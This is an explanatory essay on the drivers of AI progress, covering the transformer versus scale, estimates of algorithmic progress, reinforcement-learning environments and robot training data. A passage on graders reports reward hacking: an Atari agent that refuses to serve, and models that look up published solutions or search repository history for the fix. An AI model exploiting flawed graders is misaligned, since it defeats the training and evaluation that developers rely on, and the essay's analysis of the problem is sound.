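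Neither o1 nor R1 needed a new kind of chip, and plenty of mathematics problems with known answers already existed. But both built on strong pre-trained models, which require a great deal of text and compute. Training DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about seven million times as much as AlexNet. Barnett, who left reasoning methods out of his catalogue, notes that training after pre-training has generally used much less compute than pre-training itself, but this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

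### New paradigms or refinements?

Residual networks and FlashAttention were extremely successful, but they were refinements because researchers who adopted them kept the same problems, data and standards. Chain-of-thought prompting was also a refinement because it changed how people used language models but not how developers trained them, although it helped lead to reasoning models.

Adversarial networks and diffusion models introduced new methods and changed the standard for judging generative models. Researchers had often judged these models by the probability they assign to images held back from training. An adversarial network doesn't provide such a probability, and Ho and colleagues admit that their diffusion model was not competitive by that measure. It succeeded because of the quality of its images. Both approaches therefore count as new paradigms within image generation, and neither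 needed a new dataset.

Reinforcement learning on tasks is the only one of the six that changed the field as a whole, and it depended on far more accumulated compute than residual networks or the two image generators. This doesn't establish a rule, because six famous successes are too few and chain-of-thought prompting depended on similar accumulated compute but remained a refinement. Adversarial networks are the clearest exception to the view that new paradigms have to wait for physical inputs. Researchers had the digit images and enough computing power to try an adversarial network in the late 1990s, so they lacked the idea, or at least some of the techniques that later made it work.

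## Did language models come from a better architecture or from scale?

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, used the transformer, a network design then only three years old, and was trained with about 45,000 times as much compute as the first transformer. The new design and the growth in scale came so close together that the history alone doesn't show which mattered more. Experiments with small models suggest that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, which would mean that part of the improvement needed both the new design and the larger scale.

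### Machine translation scaled up first

Language models had already reached web scale in the 2000s, using a different method. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts a 2005 talk by Franz Och, a translation researcher at Google. His system relied on an n-gram model, which predicts a word from how often it has followed the previous few words in a large body of text. Och showed that accuracy rose by a similar amount each time Google doubled the text, up to more than a trillion words. Google beat its rivals by a margin the audience had thought impossible, simply by enlarging the training text.

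By 2013, cheaper computing and better software let an academic group with modest hardware win the annual contest for translation into English, but the field soon abandoned the group's method. Chip makers had turned to parallel designs because smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power, and GPUs made it practical to train neural networks for translation. The main ideas were older. Researchers had put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, and the encoder-decoder design, in which one network reads the sentence and another writes the translation, dates from 1997. By 2016, neural systems had swept the annual contests and Google Translate had switched to one.

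This history suggests that web text alone did not produce modern language models. Google's 2007 n-gram model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as GPT-3. But an n-gram model mostly stores counts of short word sequences, so it learns little about sequences it has never seen. Extra compute also does little to improve what it learns from a given text.

### From eight GPUs to GPT-3

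In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation. Unlike recurrent networks, it could make good use of GPUs in training. The larger of two versions trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. It beat all earlier single models at English-to-French translation, using less than a quarter of the previous best model's training compute. A well-equipped university laboratory could have managed its training run, which took about fifteen times as much compute as AlexNet's.

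Pre-training didn't require the transformer either. ELMo, an influential pre-trained model from early 2018, used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were then the standard kind of recurrent network.

The training text came from the web and needed no labels, but it had to be filtered for quality. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, which gave it a free measure of quality. OpenWebText, a public imitation of that dataset, has about 9 billion tokens, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered crawl of the wider web.

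Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23, FLOP. Chips had become perhaps ten times faster at this work since 2017, so most of the increase in compute came from using more of them for longer. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a transformer's loss falls smoothly and predictably as the model and its training text grow. This helped to justify the expense, because a developer could estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying for it.

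In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the contributions of scale and better methods with a statistical model of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They attribute about 93% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to more weights and more text, and only 7% to better methods. But their main model assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and there is now good reason to doubt that.

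### How an advantage can grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. A language model's performance is usually measured by its loss in predicting the next token. Some of that loss is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the excess loss, tends to fall as a power of compute.

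Suppose the excess loss at compute C is k × C^−a for the old method and m × C^−b for the new one. The new method matches the old one's loss at compute C′, where m × C′^−b = k × C^−a. C′ is therefore a constant times C^(a/b), so the gain, C/C′, is a constant times C^(1 − a/b). If a = b, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows without limit as C increases, as long as both power laws hold.

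In an invented example with a = 0.06 and b = 0.08, the gain grows as C^0.25. If the two methods tie at 10^16 FLOP, the new method needs only 10^19 FLOP to match the old one at 10^20, a gain of ten. At 10^24 FLOP the gain is a hundred, but at 10^12 it is a tenth, which means the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one.

### Gundlach's small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether real improvements behave like this. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given loss about every eight months, or reduce it by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. But Gundlach and colleagues found a far smaller gain when they tested the best-known innovations on a small transformer with 3.6 million weights.

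The researchers undid one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Undoing a newer way to encode the positions of words raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and undoing a newer activation function raised it by 1.17. Moving the normalisation step back to its later point in each layer raised it by 1.87. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early transformer, gives 21.7, but a direct comparison of the LSTM with the modern transformer showed a gain of only 7.9. The researchers suspect that the parts of a design suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a new network than among other old parts.

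They then trained each design at many sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM, and fitted power laws to the excess loss. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for a 2017-style one, so later refinements hardly changed the slope. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067. By the formula above, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The measured gap widened from 7.9 times at around 10^15 FLOP to 29 times at the larger budgets they compared.

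The other change whose value grew with scale was a correction to the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that weights and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. GPT-3 had learned from fewer than two tokens per weight, while Chinchilla used about twenty. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by about 11 at GPT-3's budget.

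Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for leading models in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and all the other innovations they considered by 2.6. Together, these reduce it by a factor of about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which the researchers use because the factors multiply. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOP would have gained a factor of only about 20 from all these methods, less than the 32 that Moore's law would provide in ten years.

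### Does Sanderson's test agree?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view using a different method in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at small scale but helps a great deal at large scale. From the training compute figures that Vaswani and colleagues published, they estimate that the transformer was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute in 2017. The low estimate comes from comparing the smaller transformer, which used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, with a competing model that used 7.7 × 10^19. The published figures are based on running time and chip speed, so they are higher than the number of operations actually performed.

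The historical figures are a useful check on the extrapolation. At the smaller transformer's budget, Gundlach's published curves imply a gain of about 90 over the LSTM. The historical figures are lower but of the same order of magnitude, although they come from translation and compare the transformer with better designs than a plain LSTM.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models of two sizes with various changes. The numbers below are compute-equivalent gains, so a value under 1 means the change made training less efficient.

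| Change | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes, which save memory or skip some comparisons between tokens, did much less harm in the larger model. This fits the prediction, but neither change improved the model. The first three are supposed to help equally at every scale, yet their combined benefit fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. It is unclear whether the benefit would keep falling, because the test covered only two sizes and 50,000 training steps, and the full-size model needs about 600,000 steps to converge.

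The two studies also disagree about how gains combine. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, the separate gains multiply to 3.65, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48. Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying the separate gains overstates the total almost threefold. The teams tested different sets of changes, which may explain the disagreement. Both conclude that the largest gains depend on compute.

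### Five orders of magnitude

Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformers used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of more than 60,000. This makes it very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value. The total also changed between versions of the study. The 2025 preprint gave more than 20,000, partly because it extrapolated to a larger budget, and the 2026 ICML abstract gives 6,930. The claim that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust, since it held in every variation they tried.

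The choice of LSTM matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because a second one made the results worse at every size they tested, though this might not hold for much larger networks. They admit that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs. Their training method also passed derivatives back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder for the LSTM to learn long-range patterns. But they used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably made the LSTM look better than longer passages would have, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers do and fall behind on later ones.

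Better recurrent networks may not share the LSTM's shallow slope. Danieli and colleagues trained large recurrent networks in parallel that matched transformers, which would have been impossible if every recurrent network had the plain LSTM's deficit. Part of that deficit may therefore come from the methods researchers used before 2017 rather than from recurrence.

Other studies' findings on scaling exponents are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers also had a steeper slope than LSTMs, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference between several designs, including one that combined the two. These comparisons all leave out how slowly LSTMs train on GPUs, so the transformer's practical lead was larger than the FLOP figures suggest.

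### Is 22,000 the right number to explain?

Ho and colleagues' estimate extends an average rate over nine years, and they write that they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They also warn that the estimate ignores scale-dependence. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which over nine years gives a gain of between about 3 million-fold and about 200-fold.

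The rate itself may be too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers don't choose the size of their datasets at random, and that those with better methods may choose differently. Extra data appears to help much less in Ho's statistical model than in controlled experiments, and the model attributes the rest of the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill roughly estimates that this overstates the rate ninefold. Because progress compounds, a rate nine times lower would turn a gain of 22,000 into a gain of about 3. That is less than Gundlach and colleagues measured directly even on small models, so the correction is probably too strong, but it still shows that 22,000 is a poor target and that coming close to it doesn't confirm a reconstruction.

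Scale-dependence could make one old idea look like steady progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, a comparison with the LSTM will show a further tenfold improvement in methods, although nobody has improved them. A commenter replied that Ho's data include models of different sizes from the same years, which could in principle separate the two effects. The data are probably too sparse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later attempt to measure progress from published models, reports having too little data to analyse scale-dependence.

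In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho largely accepts the criticism of his own estimate. He agrees that a few scale-dependent changes probably explain much of the measured gain, but objects to the "heroically" long extrapolation and the lack of experiments on data. He also points to improvements that growing compute cannot explain. For example, OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice exam, although both used about the same amount of training compute. That implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to five each year.

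Better training text is one likely cause of the improvement in language models. Patel and Han combined the model recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by only 3.7. Most of the later datasets are different selections from the same crawl of the web, so much of the gain from data came from better choices about which pages to keep. That gain may not carry over to the largest models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Patel and Han also think that many new recipes were mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, which a test on small models would not show.

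The study may also understate scale-dependence. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of a large network for each token, save a factor of two in compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. It is a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and a factor of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates don't agree well, but both are far above a factor of two.

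### Dividing the credit

If the gain from an idea depends on compute, its share of the credit depends on when researchers add it. Those who replaced the LSTM with a modern transformer at 10^15 FLOP would credit the switch with saving a factor of about eight and attribute the remaining gain to compute. Those who first scaled the LSTM to 2023 budgets and then switched would credit even an early transformer with a factor in the hundreds. Barnett's catalogue of innovations doesn't settle this, because it records the compute used to test each idea but not how the idea's value changed afterwards.

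*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of compute limiting the gains from better methods. It models capability as min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises. Real methods are less rigid, since some refinements help at any scale.

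Gundlach's curves give a rough estimate of what compute alone would have achieved. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would predict text about as well as a modern transformer trained with 4 × 10^19, which is only about six times the compute used to train the original transformer. If this estimate is even roughly right, the large increase in compute would have achieved little without the transformer or another design that scaled as well. The transformer also needed that increase to become more than an excellent translation program.

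Compute also affects which ideas people find. Gundlach and colleagues note that limits on compute can prevent researchers from recognising a scale-dependent idea, as well as from benefiting from it. This matters for automated researchers working on fixed hardware. Saphra and colleagues are more hopeful that methods developed on cheap hardware will work at industrial scale, but the history they recount includes a counterexample. Translation researchers spent years improving small systems with grammatical structure, but Google's large n-gram system had none when it was retired. Conversely, Forethought argues that large budgets make a scale-dependent idea hard to miss, since even a badly built transformer would now easily beat an LSTM.

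The Chinchilla correction shows why the date of an idea can mislead. Anyone could have proposed the correction in 2017, since it needed no new chip. But it would have saved almost no compute at the original transformer's budget, where Gundlach's formula gives a saving factor of almost exactly 1.

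## Do learning agents have to wait for environments?

A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, but reinforcement learning needs an environment where an agent can try things and receive rewards. Recordings are a poor substitute. A recorded chess game, for example, doesn't show what would have happened after a different move. An environment is therefore an input like a dataset, except that its examples depend on what the agent does.

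A good training environment is fast, because agents often need millions of attempts. The trainer can reset it when the agent fails, and it scores each attempt without a person watching. Few real-world settings have all three properties, but many games do.

### Atari games and deep Q-networks

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave learning agents access to dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The software passes an agent's joystick movements to an emulator and returns the screen, with the change in score as the reward. It runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the console's speed, and can save a game and restore it later.

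A program can play much better if it can return to earlier states of a game. One program used saved states to try out sequences of moves before choosing one, and it scored 290,700 points on the game Asterix. The best learning agent, which could not do this, scored 987. But the search took about 15 seconds per action, or some 15 hours for five minutes of play.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a convolutional network, the deep Q-network (DQN), to play Atari games from the pixels alone. The network estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. If the agent receives a reward r and ends up in situation s′, a better estimate is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is a discount factor below 1 and the maximum is over the possible next actions. With γ = 0.9, a reward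 of 1 and a best next value of 5, the better estimate is 5.5, so training would raise an estimate of 4. The program trained on random samples from the last million frames, because consecutive frames are so similar that learning from them in order can be unstable.

DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Training took ten million frames. The emulator can produce that many in about half an hour, while playing them in real time would take almost two days.

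DeepMind probably didn't have to wait for the Arcade Learning Environment, even though it appeared only 17 months before DQN. The games were decades old, an emulator already existed, and DeepMind could probably have written the connecting software itself. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) credits GPUs, since games researchers had considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate. Mnih and colleagues reused the AlexNet team's GPU code and cropped the screen to a square because that code accepted only square images.

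The environment's larger contribution was to give researchers a shared test. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built some of the assumptions in DQN's design into simple linear features and got competitive scores without a deep network. They could compare the two methods because both played the same games. But sharing the software didn't fully standardize the test. By 2017 researchers were evaluating their agents in so many different ways that Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) raised concerns about the inconsistency in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

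### Go, where compute becomes data

A short program can simulate Go perfectly because the rules fully define the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Its network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. Before every move in training, a search uses these estimates to explore 800 continuations, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's estimates alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the final result, and the improved network plays the next games.

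AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and only 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. In Go, it played 21 million games in 34 hours, which would take a person about 2,400 years at one game an hour without sleep. With a perfect simulator, a developer can turn compute into training data. Because the agent plays against itself, the data get harder as it improves.

The simulator didn't determine when this happened, however. Researchers had been writing Go programs for decades, and Plaat recalls that the programs had stagnated at around the level of a strong amateur. The program TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon through self-play some 20 years before DQN, but early attempts to repeat this in chess and Go were less successful. The environments were ready in all three games, but researchers still lacked a combination of search, deep networks and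 a great deal of compute.

### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI tried to provide environments on a much larger scale with Universe, a platform that let an agent operate ordinary software through screen pixels, a keyboard and a mouse. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the first release had about a thousand environments, and its designers hoped to repeat ImageNet's success. Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that apply their experience to new problems. Clark (2016) wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that the new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets".

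Universe didn't produce the algorithms that Sutskever hoped for. One could blame the platform, which was a poor training environment. Only 100 of its 1,000 Flash games had a reward function, and the software had to read the score off the screen with another neural network. The games also ran in a real browser, so the agent had to cope with delays.

World of Bits, a companion project for web tasks, is a better test. OpenAI's simplified version had 80 small tasks, from clicking a button to answering a message in a simulated email program. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wrote in *World of Bits* that agents still performed far worse than people. OpenAI had already found that trial and error failed on some browser tasks that an agent could learn by copying human demonstrations. This suggests the network could represent a solution but was unlikely to find it by chance.

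*Learning to Navigate the Web*, a 2019 paper, describes the same problem in a flight-booking task with about 100 page elements and more than 14 million possible instructions, where most attempts gave the agent no signal to learn from. If a task takes ten correct clicks in a row and each page has 100 elements, a random agent succeeds with probability 100^−10, or one in 10^20. Even with 100,000 times as many attempts, it has almost no chance of a single success. An agent that already understands the page well enough to get each click right 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of its attempts.

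OpenAI returned to the problem with ChatGPT agent in 2025. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, developer Casey Chu said the part that operates a computer was codenamed "World of Bits 2". Chu estimated that training used something like 100,000 times as much compute as the original project. This time the team started from a large pre-trained model. Developer Issa Fulford explained that a model has to manage a basic version of the task before reinforcement learning can improve it.

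### Prior knowledge or experience?

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, generalises from this history in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into algorithms, environments and priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades on algorithms, and OpenAI then focused on environments. In Yao's view, the missing component was the priors, which came from language pre-training, a method developed for other reasons.

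Yao's experience shows that pre-training alone was not enough. Around 2019 he trained an agent based on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game and could not transfer what it had learned to another. He thinks it needed to be able to reason in words before acting. A player who can think "the dungeon is dangerous and I need a weapon" can use general knowledge in an unfamiliar game. Yao concludes that once an agent has the priors from pre-training and an environment that lets it reason before acting, the algorithm may be the most trivial part.

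His argument is convincing about the order of events. Scored computer tasks existed by 2017, and capable agents appeared only years later, so the environments were not the last thing needed. But this doesn't mean that the missing piece was an idea, because building a strong prior takes enormous amounts of text and compute. GPT-2 was also tiny by later standards, so a larger model might have transferred better even without explicit reasoning.

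Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree that game-playing agents failed to move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and that training on human text solved this by covering a huge variety of tasks. But they argue that imitation cannot take a system far beyond the people it imitates, and that developers have used or will soon use most of the text that could still improve a strong model. They expect the next source of data to be the agent's own experience. Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

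AlphaProof's environment has the same advantages as Go, since a computer checks each proof quickly and exactly. Silver and Sutton want to extend the approach to real life, where a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. They are right that the world is full of measurable signals, but these arrive slowly (a sleep tracker records 365 nights a year per user), and the agent can't reset a person and try again. They suggest that an agent could learn a model of how the world responds and plan with it. This would require fewer real attempts, but the model would have to be accurate.

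### What an environment costs

Developers now mostly train agents in copies of the software and files people work with. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI, report that an environment usually consists of the actions the model can take and the files or applications those actions affect. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. For a programming task, the developer copies a code repository at a moment when some of its tests fail and asks the model to fix the bug. The grader then runs the tests. For office work, the developer might build a copy of a spreadsheet program or an imitation of a travel website, and the grader compares the model's answer with a reference.

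SemiAnalysis reports that a simple website copy costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds for ChatGPT agent, which implies a total of at least several million dollars. Barber and Denain heard a figure of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

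Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for each task. At $15 per million tokens, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50. If the model makes 64 attempts at a time and the developer uses the task five times, the total is $480, or $2,400 if each attempt is five times as long. Spending that much on a badly made $200 task would be wasteful. However, Mechanize sells RL tasks, and $15 was what customers paid for Grok 4, which is probably well above what it costs a developer to run its own model.

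Tasks also have to match the model's ability, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. One interviewee would drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. So, unlike in self-play, a task stops being useful as the model improves.

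The interviewees said the main obstacle is producing more tasks without letting quality fall. They said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Like ImageNet, environments depend on organised human labour.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this industry matters much in the long run. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might need. If models soon learn on the job as people do, he argues, preparing them in advance is pointless, and if they don't, human-level AI is not close. But practice in many environments may be how a model learns to learn on the job.

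### Does variety help?

Developers publish little about their environments, so direct evidence is limited. In *SWE-smith* (2025), John Yang and colleagues used programs and language models to insert bugs into 128 working code repositories, producing about 50,000 tasks. When they drew the same number of training examples from more repositories, the model did better on unfamiliar code, with diminishing returns. They trained it to copy successful attempts rather than with reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning by trial and error.

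DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning more directly for its model V3.2, released in December 2025. An AI agent wrote 1,827 environments, each with a small database, tools for using it, and programs that check answers to its tasks. Training on these tasks alone improved the model's scores on three tests of tool use, while training only on programming and web search did not. The variety of the environments may explain the difference, but the artificial tasks also resembled the tests more closely than programming and search did. Barber and Denain's interviewees had doubts about transfer between unlike tasks, and one said that skills from mathematics problems carry over less well than others.

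### Can AI build its own environments?

These two projects show that AI can already write useful environments, at least for programming and tool use. Both use tasks that are easier to check than to solve. If a repository passes its tests before a program inserts a bug, the same tests can show whether an agent has fixed the bug. Developers can also remove faulty tasks by discarding any that are never solved, as DeepSeek did with tasks that its model failed in all 100 attempts, but this risks removing hard but valid tasks too.

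Generated worlds go further by replacing the simulator with a neural network. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, produces an explorable scene from a written description. It predicts each new frame from the earlier ones and the user's actions, at 24 frames per second, and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. At that speed, one copy of Genie 3 would take almost five days to generate DQN's ten million frames. The system also has no built-in score. Its main advantage is variety, because a developer can ask for a new world in a sentence instead of paying engineers to build one. But unlike a Go simulator, which applies the game's exact rules, Genie 3 has only the rules it learned from its training data, so an agent may learn to rely on something that would not happen in reality.

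Graders are a harder problem, because agents have long exploited weak scoring. Bellemare and colleagues found that the best simple strategy in Atari's Tennis was to refuse to serve, which kept the agent from losing any points. Barber and Denain report subtler tricks in modern models, which might look up a published solution or search a repository's history for the later change that fixed the bug. Their interviewees called resistance to such cheating the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

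A small flaw in the grader can have a large effect because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of its attempts and exploits the flaw in another 5%. Five of every seven rewarded attempts are then cheating, and further training will make the model better at cheating. More compute makes this worse because it allows more attempts, and so more chances to discover the flaw.

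In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown of the environment company Prime Intellect pointed out that many real tasks have no checkable answer, and people have only a developing sense of what the agent should have done. Even in programming, a solution can pass every test but be badly designed. A language model can grade such work against a list of criteria, but if similar models write the task, attempt it and grade it, they may share blind spots. Engineers can look for these by reading the agents' attempts, but that requires much of the human labour that automation was supposed to save.

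## Is robotics held back by data or by ideas?

Unlike web text, detailed records of physical work hardly existed until people began making them to train robots. To learn by imitation, a robot's policy (the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement) needs examples that pair camera images and joint positions with the motor commands that followed. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and notes that robots have no equivalent. A cooking video shows roughly where the cook's hands went, but not how hard they gripped. Robots also differ in their joints and hands, so a recording from one is only partly useful for another.

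### Four sources of robot data

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and every joint angle. The recordings match what the robot can do, but each hour of recording requires a robot and an operator. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

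Companies increasingly record people instead. Workers wear cameras and hand trackers, or do the task with a handheld version of a robot's gripper. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert who said an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, or roughly $100 in total. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has a million hours of such recordings and released a tenth of them in November 2026.

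Robots that already do useful work produce data as a by-product. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg reports that machines from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. His editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), also discusses simulation, the fourth source.

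| Source | Cost | Largest amount mentioned here | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | About 1 year in 2025 | Exact commands for that robot, but clumsy movements |
| Simulation | Computing time and the work of building scenes | Thousands of years | Good for walking and flying, poor for handling objects |
| Recordings of people | About $100 an hour | 114 years (NVIDIA) | Real objects and skilled movements, but no robot commands or joint forces |
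| Robots at work | Low, once customers pay for the robots | 22 years (Ambi) | Exact, but from a narrow range of tasks |

### Walking, learned in simulation

Trial and error on a real legged robot is slow, and Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues warn in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that it can damage the machine. Simulators avoid both problems. MuJoCo, which Emanuel Todorov and colleagues introduced in 2012, calculates how jointed bodies move and collide, and it became a standard tool for reinforcement learning. But a policy that walked well in simulation often fell over on a physical robot. This loss of performance, called the sim-to-real gap, arises because real motors respond late, floors vary in friction, and a robot's weight differs slightly from its model's.

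Domain randomisation is one remedy. The simulator varies friction, mass and motor delay between attempts, so the policy has to cope with a range of conditions that may include those of the real robot. OpenAI measured the benefit in 2018 with a robot hand that turned a block to requested positions. With randomisation, the physical hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with zero without it. The simulator and the hand were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the idea. But randomisation also raised the simulated experience needed from about 3 years to about 100, which OpenAI generated in two days on more than 6,000 processor cores.

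GPU simulators made this kind of experience much faster to generate. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, released in 2021, calculates the physics on the same chip that trains the network, which avoids copying data back and forth. Nikita Rudin and colleagues used it in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to train a policy on 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, at once. On a single GPU, the policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on stairs and rough terrain in about twenty, and it also worked on the real robot. The learning algorithm dated from 2017, though the team had to adjust its settings. Training took about 1,500 rounds of 100,000 samples each. At 50 samples per simulated second, that is 3 million seconds, or five weeks of walking for one robot.

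Robots could learn to walk without the GPU simulator, however. By 2019 ANYmal's developers had trained walking policies within hours on a desktop computer, after fitting a small network to the measured behaviour of the robot's motors. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot without simulation, and it learned to walk in about two hours of real practice. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) cut this to 20 minutes with a more efficient learning method. These gaits were simple, though. Simulation had a large advantage for stairs and acrobatics, where a robot falls constantly while it is learning, and fast simulators let researchers test several ideas in an afternoon.

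### Why objects are harder than stairs

A walking robot mostly needs an accurate model of its own body and a rough one of the ground. If a foot slips slightly, the next step can correct the error. A robot that handles objects has to deal with shapes and materials that nobody has measured. Goldberg explains that grasping involves contacts that change, tiny deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass.

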